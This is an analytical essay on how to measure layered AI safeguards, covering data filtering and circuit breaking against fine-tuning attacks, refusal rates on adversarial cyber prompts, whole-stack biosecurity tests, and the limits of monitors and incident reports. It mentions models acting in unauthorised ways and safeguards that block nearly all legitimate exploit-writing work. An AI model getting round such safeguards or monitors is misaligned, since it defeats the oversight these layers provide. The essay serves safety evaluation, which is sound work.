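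*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the on/off test. It deals with models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public, so anyone can alter them. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final phase. Their weaker filter was identical in the main phase but used a second classifier in the final phase and removed only 5 percent there. They also tested circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, alone and with data filtering.

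The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the filtered-out subject, using 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), over ten times as much as models with only the later safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, which is the nearest equivalent here to a count of false alarms. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but circuit breaking helped with that. The study tested each layer alone and both together, so its results can show what one adds to the other. None of the defences, including the combination, held against the hardest attacks in the study.

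The measure has a limited range. O'Brien and colleagues used questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent, and they trained their ordinary model only until it scored about 50 percent. If filtering alone brought a model down to 25 percent, this test could not show any further benefit from circuit breaking. Ablating a safeguard that acts on the training data also takes much longer than switching off a filter, because every setting requires a new model.

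OpenAI's refusal tests for Astra measure one layer in isolation. On cyber prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 88.4 to 94.4, and Sol refused 59 percent. One would expect an interval that wide from about 350 independent prompts. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because the prompts came from attackers that had practised on earlier models. OpenAI also warns that the results do not represent ordinary traffic.

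According to the system card, these tests cover only one layer and exclude the classifiers OpenAI uses in its products. If a classifier caught 90 percent of the prompts that Astra failed to refuse, 0.85 percent would get past both. If it caught only half, because the same prompts were hard for both, 4.25 percent would. A refusal rate and a classifier score measured separately cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate.

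SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. The combination refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3 percent of the benign ones. For Sol the figures were 66.2 and 99 percent. The share of harmful requests that got an answer therefore fell by about half, from 33.8 to 17.1 percent, while the share of benign requests refused rose from 1 to 4.7 percent. With 100 harmful and 9,900 benign requests, that would mean stopping about 17 more of the former and refusing about 370 more of the latter. (SecureBio's benign requests may well be harder to recognise as benign than ordinary ones.)

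This test covers the whole stack, and it cannot show which layer produced the improvement because OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together. Subtracting the score from another test would not answer the question either. Astra alone scored 0.998 for safe answers on OpenAI's own most severe biology prompts, but that test used different prompts and scoring from SecureBio's. Comparing its score with SecureBio's 82.9 percent would misleadingly suggest that adding safeguards made the system worse.

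The system card does include one comparison of two settings on the same kinds of task, but it measures how much legitimate work the safeguards block. Under the usual restrictions, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a trial attack to confirm a security flaw. It completed 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved security specialists looser restrictions. Specialists need such trials to decide which flaws to repair first, so the usual restrictions block almost all of one useful kind of work. They presumably block many attackers too, but the comparison tests the restrictions only as a package, so it cannot show whether a lighter package would have stopped as much misuse.

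Incident reports cannot replace such tests. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of models behaving in unexpected or unauthorised ways. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company said the reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Six incidents would be a rate of 1 percent if there were 600 runs, or one in a million if there were six million. The reports are still useful for choosing what to test, since each describes a demand that testers might not have thought of.

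### How OpenAI describes its partial safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its standard to safeguards as a group. It requires a system with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the "Critical" level, which Astra has reached for cybersecurity, the requirement also applies during development. The standard does not set a miss probability for any layer, so an acceptable system can include a weak filter, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient.

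The September 2026 texts rank alignment, meaning the training of a model to behave as intended, above monitoring. The *Safety overview* calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". *Path to Astra* adds that monitors "cannot replace good alignment" and that OpenAI hopes future models will never trigger them. That is a reasonable aim for the models, but OpenAI would then have to keep testing the monitors with planted cases, because a lack of alerts alone would not show that they work.

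By November, the company's reliance on monitoring varied by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. Once more people can use the model, alignment and system-level controls matter more. This fits the earlier ranking, which was about a released product. A monitor good enough to back up a well-tested model may therefore not be good enough for an early version of the next one.

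OpenAI's system card argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards is less worrying. The company therefore accepts layers that sometimes fail and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction".

Safeguards that work only some of the time can still offer protection when combined with bans. Suppose a person needs five separate answers, and the safeguards let through 17 percent of such requests at random. The person would need about 29 attempts on average, and about 24 of them would fail. If the company bans anyone after ten refusals, the chance of getting all five answers first is only about 7 percent. Without bans, a patient person would eventually succeed. Bans also do little if people can easily open new accounts, or if the safeguards have a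 fixed gap that covers everything the person needs. This reasoning does not apply to an AI agent that could do serious damage with a single action.

A safety case would have to set out such reasoning and the evidence for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, so a case for a chatbot would not automatically cover an agent. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" in its 29 September guidelines on training and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also recommend a live monitor tuned to miss as little as possible, with alerts that can summon a person and pause a run automatically.

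In its November text, OpenAI claims that if one layer fails, others help to prevent or limit the harm. This is the claim in the text that most needs evidence, and whether it holds depends on how the other layers perform on the cases that the failed layer missed. OpenAI has tried to make its biology safeguards fail independently by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. That is a good design choice, but separately trained systems can still fail on the same requests. The company could check for this by collecting harmful requests that the model answered and testing the classifiers on them. If the classifiers caught 90 percent of harmful requests in general but only 40 percent of those, a safety case should use the 40 percent figure.
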